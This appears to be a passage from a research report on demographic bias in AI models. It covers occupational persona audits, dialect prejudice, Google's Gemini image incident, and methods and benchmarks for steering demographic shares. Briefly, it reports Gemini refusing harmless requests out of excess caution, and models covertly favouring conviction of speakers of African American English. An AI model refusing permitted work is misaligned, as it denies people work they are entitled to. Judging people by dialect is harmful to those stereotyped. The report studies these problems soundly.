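| Asian | +12 | +3.4 | +2.10 |

The paper's abstract presents the average gaps as results of this decomposition, but the shifts are different quantities. For example, the models added only 3.4 points to the Asian share at the median occupation. Because the slope was steep, much of the average excess came from occupations where Asian workers were already relatively common. Among the extreme individual results, the Asian share of biologists in Mistral's personas was 87 points above the BLS figure.

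For Black workers, the slope is far below 1 because the curve is flat and close to zero, so the low slope is not evidence of milder stereotyping, as it normally would be. The published coefficients imply that at the median occupation, where about 11% of actual workers are Black, only about 0.3% of the personas were. Black personas appeared in larger numbers in only a few jobs, such as security guard and bus driver in GPT-4's output.

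The results for gender are less consistent, and the direction of the shift depends on the calculation. Women were modestly over-represented on average, but in the regression that pools all four models, their share at the median occupation is 6.1 points below the actual share. In separate regressions, it is 7 to 11 points above the actual share for GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral, and 7.6 points below it for Gemini. The exaggeration is more consistent, since all four models had slopes above 1, though only by 0.05 to 0.19.

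### The same worker repeated

The regression compares occupations with one another. To see how much variety the models produced within each occupation, van der Linden and colleagues used two further measures. The top-group share is the percentage of personas in the most common group. Shannon entropy takes every group into account:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is each group's share. With two genders, H is 1 for an equal split and 0 when everyone has the same gender. A 70/30 split has an entropy of 0.88 and a 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.47, so moving from the first to the second removes nearly half of the variety by this measure.

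In the median occupation, the most common gender accounted for 100% of personas from DeepSeek and Mistral, 99% from GPT-4 and 89% from Gemini. Average gender entropy ranged from 0.15 for Mistral to 0.45 for Gemini, compared with 0.66 in the BLS data.

A model can match the majority gender in an occupation and still leave out the minority. If women hold 70% of the jobs and all 10,000 workers a model generates are women, about 3,000 men are missing. A typical worker may be a reasonable response to a request for one profile, and the omission becomes visible only when the request is repeated thousands of times. The researchers propose testing whether asking for "a random" engineer produces more variety than asking for "a typical" engineer.

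In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, most personas had the gender that is in the minority in the actual workforce. In 20 of these 27, most personas were women although most workers are men. Women are 23% of actual chefs, but all four models produced mostly female chefs. Of the engineers Gemini produced, 78% were women, compared with 15% of actual engineers.

Entropy doesn't capture such a reversal. Gemini's engineers had an entropy of 0.76, compared with 0.61 for the actual workforce, so by this measure they were only somewhat more varied. The same limitation affects Gemini's results for race. Its average entropy for race was 1.26, close to the BLS figure of 1.32, while the other three models scored between 0.62 and 0.83. Yet Gemini's racial mix was wrong, with the largest shift against White workers, at −44.3 points, and Hispanic personas making up 99.9% of its housekeepers.

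Salaries for software developers were an exception to the usual direction of bias. The BLS reports that men in this occupation earn about $14,000 a year more than women, but three of the four models gave men and women identical salaries. A model can therefore exaggerate the gender imbalance in an occupation while understating its pay gap.

Van der Linden and colleagues think the similarities between models from three countries point to shared sources, such as common training text. This is plausible, but they could not check it without access to that text. They also used a single prompt, and developers have since retired some of the models.

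### More women, in nearly the same order

*More Women, Same Stereotypes* used stories instead of profiles. Ten models each wrote 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations, and a program inferred the main character's gender from their name. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men made up that share in only five.

A model can raise the share of women in every job without changing how the jobs rank by that share. If women hold 10%, 40% and 80% of three jobs and a model raises these to 55%, 85% and 98%, the order stays the same. The study ranked occupations by the share of men among each model's invented workers and compared the rankings with the BLS figures and with human ratings of how male or female each occupation seems. All ten models' rankings matched the ratings better than they matched the BLS figures. For the largest version of Gemma 2, Kendall's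 tau was 0.72 with the ratings and 0.62 with the BLS figures, so about 86% and 81% of pairs of occupations were in the same order. For GPT-4o, the values were closer, at 0.57 and 0.54.

The ratings may have an advantage in this comparison because they cover specific jobs, while the BLS often combines several. For example, "writer" and "author" have separate ratings but share one BLS figure. The ratings also date from 2003 and the BLS figures from 2023. A closer match with the ratings could mean that the models learned stereotypes, or that they learned from text about an older workforce.

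Women are not over-represented in every test. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* also found that men were 82% of the characters written by GPT-2 XL, an older model without post-training. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) measured which pronouns 22 models used when completing text about 40 occupations. In almost all the models, "he" dominated in jobs stereotyped as male and "she" was over-produced in those stereotyped as female. For the female jobs, Gemini 1.5 Flash used "she" in more than 45% of completions and "he" in less than 4%. When the same model invented named characters for stories, it wrote far more women than the BLS figures would suggest. The difference in task may explain much of the disagreement, because a correction learned for inventing characters may not carry over to choosing a pronoun.

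### Dialect and the stereotypes of 1933

Counting invented characters shows whether a model's output has changed, but not whether the associations behind it have. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested for these associations without stating anyone's race. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They asked twelve models to describe the person who said each one.

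For each adjective, they measured how much more probable the model considered it after one version than after the other. With matched pairs, the score is the average of

log [P(adjective | African American English) / P(adjective | standard English)]

A positive score means the model associates the adjective more with African American English. If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the African American English version and 1% after the other version, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69.

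The researchers compared the results with a series of psychological studies, beginning in 1933, in which Americans chose adjectives to describe African Americans. When a prompt named African Americans, the models' adjectives most closely matched the answers from 2012. When only the dialect differed, they most closely matched the answers from 1933, and the strongest associations included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing does not explain the result.

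The models may have learned the stereotypes from modern text rather than text written in the 1930s, since Hofmann and colleagues point out that the modern web contains parodies of African American English. They also claim that the models are more negative than any recorded human stereotype, but the people in the human studies judged a named group, while the models judged tweets. People discriminate against speakers of the dialect too, so the results are strong evidence of prejudice but not of amplification.

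The models also associated speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the defendant's statement was the only evidence, they chose to convict 68.7% of the time when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English.

To find out whether post-training helps, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when the prompt named the group. For speakers of African American English, it did not change significantly (−1.15 before and −1.03 after). They suggest that developers know to remove open racism from training data but have no examples that teach a model to treat African American English and standard American English equally.

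The two GPT models could differ in other ways, so an experiment that changes only the training is more convincing. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, trained Llama 3 8B with three methods based on preferences between answers, and Mistral with one of them. The associations with dialect barely changed, while those with named racial groups changed more.

Barnhart and colleagues' other results differ from those of the earlier study. Llama 3 associated both the most unfavourable and the most favourable traits with African American English, and the neutral ones with standard English. It described African Americans negatively when the group was named, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found positive descriptions. Barnhart and colleagues warn that the measurements for named groups vary a lot because there are few words for each group.

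Newer models still show the problem in some cases. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on fifteen pairs of sentences, each with one sentence in African American English and one in standard English. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to choose between software engineer and janitor, it chose janitor for 14 of the 15 writers of African American English and 8 of the 15 writers of standard English. Phi-4 Mini showed the smallest difference overall. The test is very small, and not all the pairs match in tone. In one pair, for example, one writer is "exhausted" and the other is "tired as hell".

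Developers may also have less material for correcting this bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. It also reports that reward models, which score answers during post-training, often rate standard English higher.

In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), most of the six models tested preferred to continue a passage of African American English in standard English. Phi-4 chose standard English 59.9% of the time, but Gemma-3 chose the dialect 63.4% of the time, so the preference is not inevitable.

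### Successive GPT models

In *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026) collected 450,000 completions of openings such as "Women can" and "Men can" from 15 versions of GPT, from GPT-2 to GPT-5, and used a program to group them by topic. Groups about rape appeared up to GPT-3.5 and were mostly about women, but there were none by GPT-4.

Wyer and colleagues argue that discrimination changed form instead of declining. In their main example, GPT-5 named breast cancer in 701 of 10,000 completions about men and in none of the 10,000 about women. Three programs that detect offensive or hostile text flagged none of these completions, because no single one is offensive.

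The difference is real, but whether it is discrimination is debatable. Breast cancer is rare in men, so people have a reason to write that men can get it, just as they have a reason to write "male nurse". The study's own check also points to some improvement. In a small sample of completions that one program had flagged as sexist and another had scored as harmless, human raters judged 77% of GPT-2's to be demeaning or stereotyped, compared with none of GPT-4's and 8% of GPT-5's.

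The study cannot show that safety training caused either change because, as Wyer and colleagues acknowledge, the models' training text, their size and the filters around them also changed over the same period. GPT-5 also refused 11.5% of the prompts about women and 0.6% of those about men, so the remaining completions are not a fair sample of what it might have written.

### Judging people side by side

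Employers who use a model to rank applicants ask it to compare existing people rather than invent them. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets, one in dialect and one in standard language, from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and politeness. When given each tweet alone, the models rated the standard version more favourably, usually by a small to moderate amount. When given both versions together, the differences grew for most traits. In DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 52% larger. Tests that present one person at a time may therefore underestimate the bias in a ranking.

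Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect in a side-by-side comparison often made the bias worse, which they describe as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' 2024 result. But Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group, not a dialect. Both findings could hold if post-training teaches a model to speak well of African Americans without reducing its bias against their dialect.

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to give each tweet in African American English the same score it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the dialect gap shrank for traits such as laziness and incoherence but grew for others, including intelligence and aggression. Results were also mixed when it rated tweets side by side.

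*More Women, Same Stereotypes* summarises two hiring tests from 2024 that used names. Nghiem and colleagues asked models to choose the best candidate from lists of names for 40 occupations and found a preference for White men. An and colleagues varied the applicant's name in requests for a hiring decision and found discrimination against Hispanic applicants, especially men. In the persona audit, by contrast, White workers were scarce and Hispanic workers over-represented. The studies used different models and tasks, so they do not directly contradict each other, but they show that a group's share of a model's invented workers does not predict how a model will treat that group's job applications.

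## Google's image generator and other attempts to set who a model depicts

A developer who dislikes the mix of people a model depicts can try to change it. The best-known attempt, which involved Google's image generator rather than a text model, failed publicly in February 2024.

### Gemini's pictures of people

At the start of that month, Google added an image generator to its chatbot, Gemini. Users who asked for historical scenes received pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, as Gizmodo (2024) reported, and Gemini apparently refused some requests for pictures of white people. According to *More of the Same*, by Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues, a request for a portrait of one of America's Founding Fathers produced people who looked Black, Asian or Indigenous. Google suspended all generation of people and published an explanation the next day, according to Fox Business' *Google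 admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the biased responses "completely unacceptable" in a staff memo quoted by Michigan Public (2024). He promised new product guidelines and more testing before launches.

Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, he wrote, and someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Separately, the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

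The soldiers are a case of overcorrection, because Google applied a fairness correction where users wanted an accurate picture. Raghavan does not explain what the tuning consisted of. It may have changed the model, the users' prompts or both. OpenAI had already changed users' prompts for DALL-E 2, an earlier image generator that drew mostly white men when asked for a chief executive. According to Biderman and colleagues, OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female". They call this a superficial fix because it leaves the model as biased as before. Unless the system checks what the user asked for, it will also add the same words to a request for a German soldier in 1943 as to a request for a chief executive.

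Google had built the feature on an image model called Imagen 2, so the pictures are not evidence of what Gemini would have written about the German army. They matter for language models because developers of both kinds of system can either leave in place the mix of people a model learned from its training data or replace it with an instructed mix. The learned mix may be badly skewed for an invented engineer, and the instructed mix may be false for a real army. Text has one advantage over images in that a story can leave a soldier's race unstated, while a picture has to show a face.

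### The factuality tax

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much a diversity instruction reduces accuracy. They compiled 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each case names a group of people in a historical event and lists the races or genders documented among them. They used GPT-4o to propose the events and extract the answers from Wikipedia passages. Two people checked 130 of the cases and found about 93% of the answers correct.

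The researchers then asked two image generators, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion, to show the faces of representative members of each group. They repeated the request with an added instruction that either asked for people from diverse racial or gender groups or raised the possibility that people of any skin colour or gender could belong to the group. For the cases about race, a program sorted the faces in each picture into seven racial categories.

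Accuracy is the share of the seven categories that a picture gets right, by including a group that was present or leaving out one that was absent. If everyone at an event was White and the picture shows White, Black and East Asian faces, it gets five of the seven right, or 71%. The table below shows DALL-E 3's results for race. The ranges cover the two diversity instructions, and the last column is calculated from the published scores.

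| Prompt | Categories right | Surplus of racial groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Diversity instruction | 56.4–56.6% | 2.0–2.2 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 62.9–64.8% | 1.5–1.6 |
| The same, with facts a language model recalled | 60.9–66.1% | 1.5–1.8 |
| The same, with facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.6–69.5% | 1.0 |

The diversity instructions lowered DALL-E 3's accuracy by about eight percentage points and Stable Diffusion's by three to five. Even without them, DALL-E 3 was often wrong and showed more racial groups than had been present. The instructions increased racial diversity in 54.7% of cases, but accuracy fell in only about two thirds of those.

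Wan and colleagues emphasise a larger figure, a 182% increase in divergence from the real level of diversity. This matches the average of four percentage changes for DALL-E 3, but the two for gender account for most of it because they start from a very low base. One of those gender results also has the same four scores as a result for Stable Diffusion, which may be a copying error. The results for race are safer to use.

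To restore the lost accuracy, the researchers had a language model read Wikipedia passages about the event, work out who took part, and add this to the image prompt alongside the diversity instruction. Accuracy then rose higher than it had been with no diversity instruction. Step-by-step reasoning was less effective because the model had no set of facts to match. It might correctly note that only men took part, then plan how to add women because the prompt asked for diversity.

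Even with retrieval, the pictures were wrong on about two of the seven categories, although some of these errors may come from the program that classified the faces. The test also favours retrieval, since the correct answers came from Wikipedia passages found by the same search method. Retrieval may work less well for events that Wikipedia covers poorly.

### Asking for a share in the prompt

Retrieval helps when a model depicts a group whose demographic make-up is documented. When the model invents a nurse, there is no such record to retrieve, so the developer must choose what share of invented nurses should come from each demographic group and then get the model to produce that share.

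Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, compared several ways of doing this in four small language models, two from the Qwen 2.5 family and two from Llama 3. They repeatedly asked for the gender of a worker in each of 39 occupations in Britain and the United States, then compared women's share of the answers with two targets, the actual workforce share and an equal split. The table shows how far women's share was from each target, in percentage points, averaged over the occupations and then over the four models (the second average is this report's calculation).

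| Method | UK workforce | US workforce | UK parity | US parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 20 | 18 | 31 | 31 |
| Prompt states the target share | 24 | 23 | 31 | 30 |
| Prompt says to follow real-world statistics | 32 | 23 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on examples in the target proportions | 13 | 20 | 7 | 7 |
| Preference training | 18 | 19 | 50 | 50 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty for missing the target | 10 | 11 | 7 | 7 |

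Stating the target in the prompt hardly changed the error when the target was parity, and increased it when the target was workforce shares. Such instructions are hard to follow because the model handles each request with no record of its other answers. To follow an instruction such as "90% men", it would have to choose at random each time, with exactly a 90% chance of choosing a man.

Showing a model its earlier answers could help in principle, but this has not worked well either. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Some prompts included the model's previous stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. Compared with the census, the stories over-represented the dominant religions and castes, and the requests for variety reduced this only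 partly and inconsistently. The researchers didn't name religion or caste as the thing to vary, so the model could comply by changing the plot. They describe the pattern as winner-take-all, with a small statistical advantage becoming near-total dominance. They believe the stories were more skewed than the training text, but could not check this because the text is private.

### Training a model towards a share

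The second approach is to rebalance the training data. For each occupation, Jiang and colleagues built a set of example answers in exactly the target proportions and fine-tuned the models on it. When the target was parity, this reduced the average error from 31 points to 7. When the target was the actual workforce share, it helped with British occupations but not with American ones. For instance, women are 21% of software developers in the United States, but in one comparison the model gave 8% women before fine-tuning on examples that matched the real share and 2% afterward.

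The accepted answers in the preference training followed the target proportions, but when the target was parity, the models ended up giving the same gender every time they were asked about an occupation, the largest possible error. Jiang and colleagues explain that this kind of training pushes a model towards a single best answer, whereas meeting a target share requires it to vary its answers.

The most successful method penalises the model directly for its distance from the target. It works as follows:

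1. The researchers choose a special token for each gender, which the model produces before the rest of its answer.
2. During training, they compare the probabilities the model gives to these tokens with the target shares, and penalise the difference.
3. A second penalty teaches the model to write an answer that matches the token.
4. In use, the system draws one of the tokens at random, according to the probabilities the model has learned, and the model continues from there.

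The first penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ p*(g) ln [p*(g) / p(g)]

Here p*(g) is the target share for gender g, and p(g) is the probability the model gives to that gender's token. For software developers with a target of 21% women, the penalty is 0.08 if the model gives women 8%, 0.18 if it gives them 50%, and zero at 21%. This is almost the same objective as ordinary training, which also has its minimum where the model's probabilities match a set of frequencies, but here the developer chooses the frequencies and applies the penalty only at the point in the text where the gender is decided.

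With this method, the average error was about 10 percentage points for workforce shares and 7 for parity. The parity error is close to the lowest the test could have shown, because each share comes from only 100 answers. A model that chose men and women with equal probability would still miss 50% by about four points on average, through chance. But fine-tuning on balanced examples did just as well on parity, so the penalty was better only for the workforce targets.

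The researchers tested general ability in two Qwen models and found little change. The largest loss was 2.4 points, on a test of following instructions. The method also worked for occupations left out of training, with errors of 8 to 10 points when the researchers trained the models on one country's workforce shares and tested them on the other's.

A more serious limitation is that the gender correction did not carry over to stories. When the researchers asked for a day in the life of someone in the occupation, the gender error stayed at about 34 points when the target was parity and 26 when it was workforce shares, almost the same as with no intervention. The method did bring the mix of positive, negative and neutral stories closer to its target. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the associations between gender and occupation that the model learned earlier are harder to override in longer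 texts. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that meets a gender target on short questions will also meet it in fiction.

### One model, two verdicts on parity

Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, had earlier fine-tuned models with a similar penalty. They took the real shares for 225 occupations from 2024 BLS figures. They tested each model on occupations and sentences it had not trained on. In three older BERT-type models, which fill in missing words, the penalty removed more than 98% of the divergence from parity. When the target was the real workforce instead, the best version removed 60% to 67% of the divergence from that target.

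Their comparison with an older method, AttenD, shows why a bias score isn't enough to judge a debiasing method. AttenD also brought the models very close to parity, but it raised the loss on ordinary text from between 0.4 and 1.0 to about 11. Guessing at random from BERT's vocabulary of some 30,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.3, so these models could no longer predict missing words. With the new penalty and a parity target, the loss rose by only 2% to 15%.

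Results for newer models that generate text are harder to interpret. Shrestha and Srinivasan report that Llama 3.1 8B was practically at parity before any correction, but Jiang and colleagues tested the same model and found it 34 to 36 points from parity.

The measure probably explains much of the disagreement. Shrestha and Srinivasan compared the model's loss on pairs of whole sentences that differ in a gendered word. If this loss is averaged over all the tokens in the sentence, as is usual, the other words dilute the difference. Suppose a model assigns the "he" version of an eight-token sentence four times the probability of the "she" version, so that it would write "he" 80% of the time. Averaging over eight tokens reduces the odds from 4 to the eighth root of 4, or about 1.19, so the score shows a split of 54% to 46%.

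The same problem affects the workforce results. Fine-tuning reduced the Llama models' divergence from workforce shares by 50% to 62% in male- and female-dominated occupations, while perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by only 1% to 6%. Balanced occupations moved slightly further from their targets, but they had started very close. But if the score is diluted in this way, a model would have to consider the "he" version more than 65,000 times as likely to reach a score of 80/20. A model that matched the workforce on this measure could therefore write almost exclusively about men in a male-dominated occupation. The researchers would need to count the men and women in generated text to find out whether it does.

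### Why the training share does not carry over

Training an image generator on pictures that show women in each profession at the rate reported by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics does not make it depict women at that rate. Biderman and colleagues describe this as an open problem in their position paper and know of no training method that solves it.

Women are 33.0% of chief executives in the BLS figures. Suppose, for illustration, that a model squares the odds in its training data, as a temperature of 0.5 did in the earlier example with pronouns. Training data with 33% women would then produce output with 20% women, and the developer would need 41% women in the data to get 33% in the output. This calculation depends on knowing the rule, which nobody does beforehand, and the rule could vary with the occupation, the wording of the prompt and the later stages of training.

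An equal split is the exception, since squaring even odds leaves them even. This may be why balanced examples worked so well for parity in the 2026 experiment, while examples in workforce proportions did not. But an equal split is unstable under such a rule, because any small imbalance grows.

Real models don't always exaggerate, either. OLMo 3 wrote about women more often after tuning, even though most of the occupation mentions that Gadhia and colleagues counted in the tuning data were male. A developer can still train a model, measure its output and adjust the data by trial and error, but this is expensive with a large model, and later training may undo the result.

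Correcting the answers afterwards, as the 2017 photograph study did, does not help much either, because that method needs a batch of predictions and a chatbot answers one user at a time.

The special-token method brings a language model within about 10 points of a workforce share when the model only has to name a gender. It fails with stories, where invented characters usually appear, so the problem is only partly solved.

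### More women, described in the same way

A model that depicts each group at the target rate may still describe the groups differently. Mickel and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to write personas and biographies for 63 occupations, using prompts that didn't specify a gender. On average, the models' outputs described more women than men. The researchers infer that developers had intervened, and they believe, based on private conversations, that the developers of commercial models already knew about the imbalance.

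They then identified the words that distinguished the texts about women from those about men, and found that the words for each gender were close to those the models used when the prompt specified that gender. Mickel and colleagues report in a later summary that some of the differences matched familiar stereotypes, such as women being "compassionate" and "empathetic". On average, the differences were greater in GPT-4o-mini than in the older GPT-3.5.

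If a model describes women in the same stereotyped way as before but writes about twice as many of them, readers will see twice as many stereotyped descriptions. This doesn't make it wrong to raise women's share, but a developer has to measure the descriptions separately.

### Which target to choose

The main argument for workforce shares is accuracy. Shrestha and Srinivasan point out that computer scientists usually call any difference between groups bias, whereas psychologists would regard a model that reflects real differences as accurate. They argue that a model that departs from reality is likely to mislead people, and that treating men and women as equal would be undesirable in health chatbots, for example. Jiang and colleagues also mention medical diagnosis.

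These examples are convincing, but they concern facts about real people. A chatbot is wrong if it tells a user that half of American software developers are women, but not if it writes a story about a female developer, because a single story isn't a claim about the profession. Across thousands of stories, a target based on workforce statistics also reproduces whatever discrimination shaped the workforce, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. The target also changes with the country and the year. Gadhia and colleagues use the BLS figures only as a reference point, which they say is not a target for models to match.

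A parity target needs no labour statistics and does not go out of date. Jiang and colleagues give educational texts as a case where a developer may want to represent all genders equally. This makes sense if a schoolbook is meant to show children which jobs they could do rather than who does them now.

Parity is harder to justify when there are more than two groups. In their tests on race, the researchers used five categories from American statistics and aimed for 20% each. A model that met this target would write about Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, a very small part of the American population, as often as about White people. Hispanic people would have no share of their own because the list does not include them. Google's stated aim of showing a "range of people" was more modest than parity. It requires only that different groups appear, which may be all someone wants when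 asking for a few pictures of football players.

A third option is to let the user decide. Raghavan wrote that Gemini should follow requests for a specific kind of person, such as a Black teacher or a white veterinarian. Jiang and colleagues likewise leave the target to whoever applies their method. The user knows whether a story is for a simulation of the labour market or a children's book, and the developer usually doesn't. But most people do not mention gender or race in their prompts, according to Mickel and colleagues, so the developer still has to choose a default. Users of a commercial chatbot also can't apply the special-token method, because it requires access to the model's weights.

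A simpler way to give users this choice is to have an ordinary program draw each character's gender at random, using the share the user has chosen, and write it into the prompt. Jiang and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison. Models follow such instructions fairly well. When Gadhia and colleagues specified a character's gender to OLMo 3, their classifier assigned the opposite gender to only 5.5% of the stories, and some of those were probably classifier errors. The method would set the share in stories as well as in short answers, but it would not reduce stereotyped descriptions.

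This is essentially what OpenAI did with DALL-E 2, except that the user would know about the added words and control how often they appear. It would repeat Google's mistake if the program added a random gender or race to a request about a real army. Before choosing a gender or race at random, the system would have to check whether the demographics of the people in the request are documented, and look them up if they are.

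## Fact-or-Fair: separating questions of fact from judgements about individuals

A model must distinguish requests for documented facts from requests where an answer would rely on stereotypes. "Which racial group has the highest poverty rate in America?" has an answer in official statistics, but they are no basis for answering "Which of these four strangers is poor?" because a group's rate doesn't identify anyone. Prompted by the Gemini incident, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark containing both kinds of question. They described it in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, later published as *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins*.

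### Statistics and strangers

The benchmark uses 19 statistics about the United States from sources such as the Census Bureau and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Six are economic (such as weekly income), five are social (such as the crime rate) and eight concern health (such as life expectancy). Fifteen can be used to compare men and women, and eighteen to compare Asian, Black, Hispanic and White people.

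For each statistic, an objective question gives the definition, lists the groups and asks which has the highest or lowest value. The subjective scenarios draw on the same statistics without asking for them. In one, a supermarket security guard judges which of four people is least likely to have been involved in a recent shoplifting incident. In another, a teacher judges which of four pupils is most likely to get good enough marks for university. GPT-4o wrote the scenarios, and a program gave each person in them a random name, age, gender and race. Huang and colleagues ran each scenario 100 times, with new profiles each time. They want models to choose at random in these scenarios, so that over many runs they choose no group more often than another.

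They then repeated the scenarios with an extra opening sentence, meant to provoke one of three errors that psychologists have described in people:

- *Representativeness bias* is judging someone by how well they fit a mental picture of their group. The added text states which race and which gender have the highest and lowest values of the statistic.
- *Attribution error* is explaining a person's behaviour by inner traits instead of circumstances, and then extending those traits to the whole group. The added text mentions a news report about one person, such as an Asian man who recovered from COVID-19.
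- *In-group/out-group bias* is favouring one's own group and thinking worse of others. The added text tells the model to assume that it is, say, a Hispanic woman.

### The four scores

The *factuality score* is the share of answers that name the correct group. The *entropy score* measures how evenly the answers are spread over the groups. For each question it takes the entropy of the answers and divides it by the largest possible value, so that it runs from 0 to 1 for any number of groups k:

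S(E) = average of [−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k]

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that name group i. The averaging comes last so that opposite leanings on different topics don't cancel out.

The *divergence score* compares the answers to the "highest" and "lowest" versions of a question:

S(KLD) = average of exp[−Σ pᵢ(high) log (pᵢ(high) / pᵢ(low))]

The sum is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The score is 1 if the model picks the same mix of people for both versions, and it falls towards 0 as the two mixes become more different. Huang and colleagues added this score because a model that always picks a man has an entropy of 0, but if it names a man as both the most likely and the least likely thief, its choices don't follow the crime statistics.

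The *fairness score* combines the last two:

S(fair) = S(E) + S(KLD) − S(E) × S(KLD)

The fairness score equals 1 whenever either of its parts does, so a model that always picks a man counts as perfectly fair. This is generous, because a school that only asks the model which pupil is most likely to succeed would get a boy every time.

The formula also makes a moderate bias look small. Suppose a model picks a man in 73% of the "highest" scenarios and 27% of the "lowest" ones. Its entropy score is 0.84 and its divergence score is 0.63, but its combined score is 0.94. GPT-4o had nearly the same scores for gender (0.84, 0.64 and 0.94) when the prompt stated the official statistics.

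### The bound on entropy

Huang and colleagues prove that accuracy limits entropy. If a model names the right group in a share a of its answers, the remaining 1 − a goes to wrong answers. Entropy is highest when the wrong answers are spread evenly, with (1 − a)/(k − 1) for each wrong group, so the entropy score can be no higher than

g(a) = −[a log a + (1 − a) log ((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / log k

With two options and 90% accuracy, this gives 0.137 + 0.332, or about 0.47. With four options and 70% accuracy, each of the three wrong groups gets 10%. The entropy is then 0.360 + 3 × 0.332 = 1.357 bits, and dividing by the maximum of 2 bits gives about 0.68. A model with chance-level accuracy can reach 1, and a model that is always right scores 0. The proof covers a single question, but because the curve is concave, the same limit applies to averages over many questions.

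The researchers call this an inherent trade-off between factuality and fairness. The bound is mathematically correct, but it applies only to two scores measured on the same answers. A factual question such as "Do men or women live longer?" doesn't need varied answers, and an answer about a particular shoplifter is no better for matching the crime statistics. A model that distinguishes the two kinds of question can be accurate on the first and even-handed on the second. GPT-4o answered 95.6% of the factual questions about gender correctly. At that accuracy, the bound limits its entropy on those questions to at most 0.26, and its entropy was 0.03. Its entropy score for gender in the plain scenarios was 0.97, which is consistent with the bound because those were different questions.

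Accuracy as the proof defines it also differs from statistical faithfulness. If women are 33% of chief executives and a model makes 33% of its invented chief executives women, its output matches the workforce and has an entropy of 0.91. To be accurate by the benchmark's definition, the model would have to produce a man every time, because only the top group counts as correct. The bound therefore doesn't show that a model has to choose between matching labour statistics and depicting a varied set of people.

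### Results for six models from 2024

Huang and colleagues tested six language models. The fairness scores below are averages over the plain scenarios and the three kinds with added text.

| Model | Facts about gender | Facts about race | Fairness, gender | Fairness, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.4% | 39.8% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 54.6% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.4% | 44.4% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
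| Llama 3.2 90B | 96.7% | 47.2% | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| WizardLM-2 | 96.7% | 44.4% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 91.1% | 52.8% | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The models did poorly on facts about race, though better than the 25% that guessing would give. The differences between them are small. Each percentage comes from 36 questions asked three times, and GPT-4o beat Qwen by two answers out of 108. Huang and colleagues suggest the scores are low because organisations define racial groups differently. Some of the official answers may also be questionable. The prompt defines voter turnout as the percentage of eligible voters who vote, but the paper describes calculating it by dividing the number of eligible voters by the population. For COVID-19 deaths, the paper uses a rate that isn't adjusted for age, and adjusting for age can change how the groups rank.

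All six models have nearly perfect combined scores on the scenarios, but those scores understate how much information about group rates can affect the models' choices. When the prompt named the race with the highest rate, the models picked a person of that race in 44% to 53% of the "highest" scenarios, about twice the 25% expected by chance. GPT-4o's divergence score for race fell from 0.75 in the plain scenarios to 0.40 with this information, while its combined score fell only from 0.99 to 0.89.

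The combined score barely detects attribution error. After a news report about one person, the models picked someone of the same race 35% to 44% of the time, but GPT-4o's fairness score hardly changed. This is probably because the person in the news varied from run to run. A model that always picked someone of the race in the latest story would, over many stories, pick every race equally often and get a perfect score. The count of matching choices, reported separately, is better evidence of this error.

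Telling a model that it belonged to a group had the weakest effect. When assigned a race, GPT-4o chose someone of that race for a favourable role 30% of the time.

### Is random choice the right ideal?

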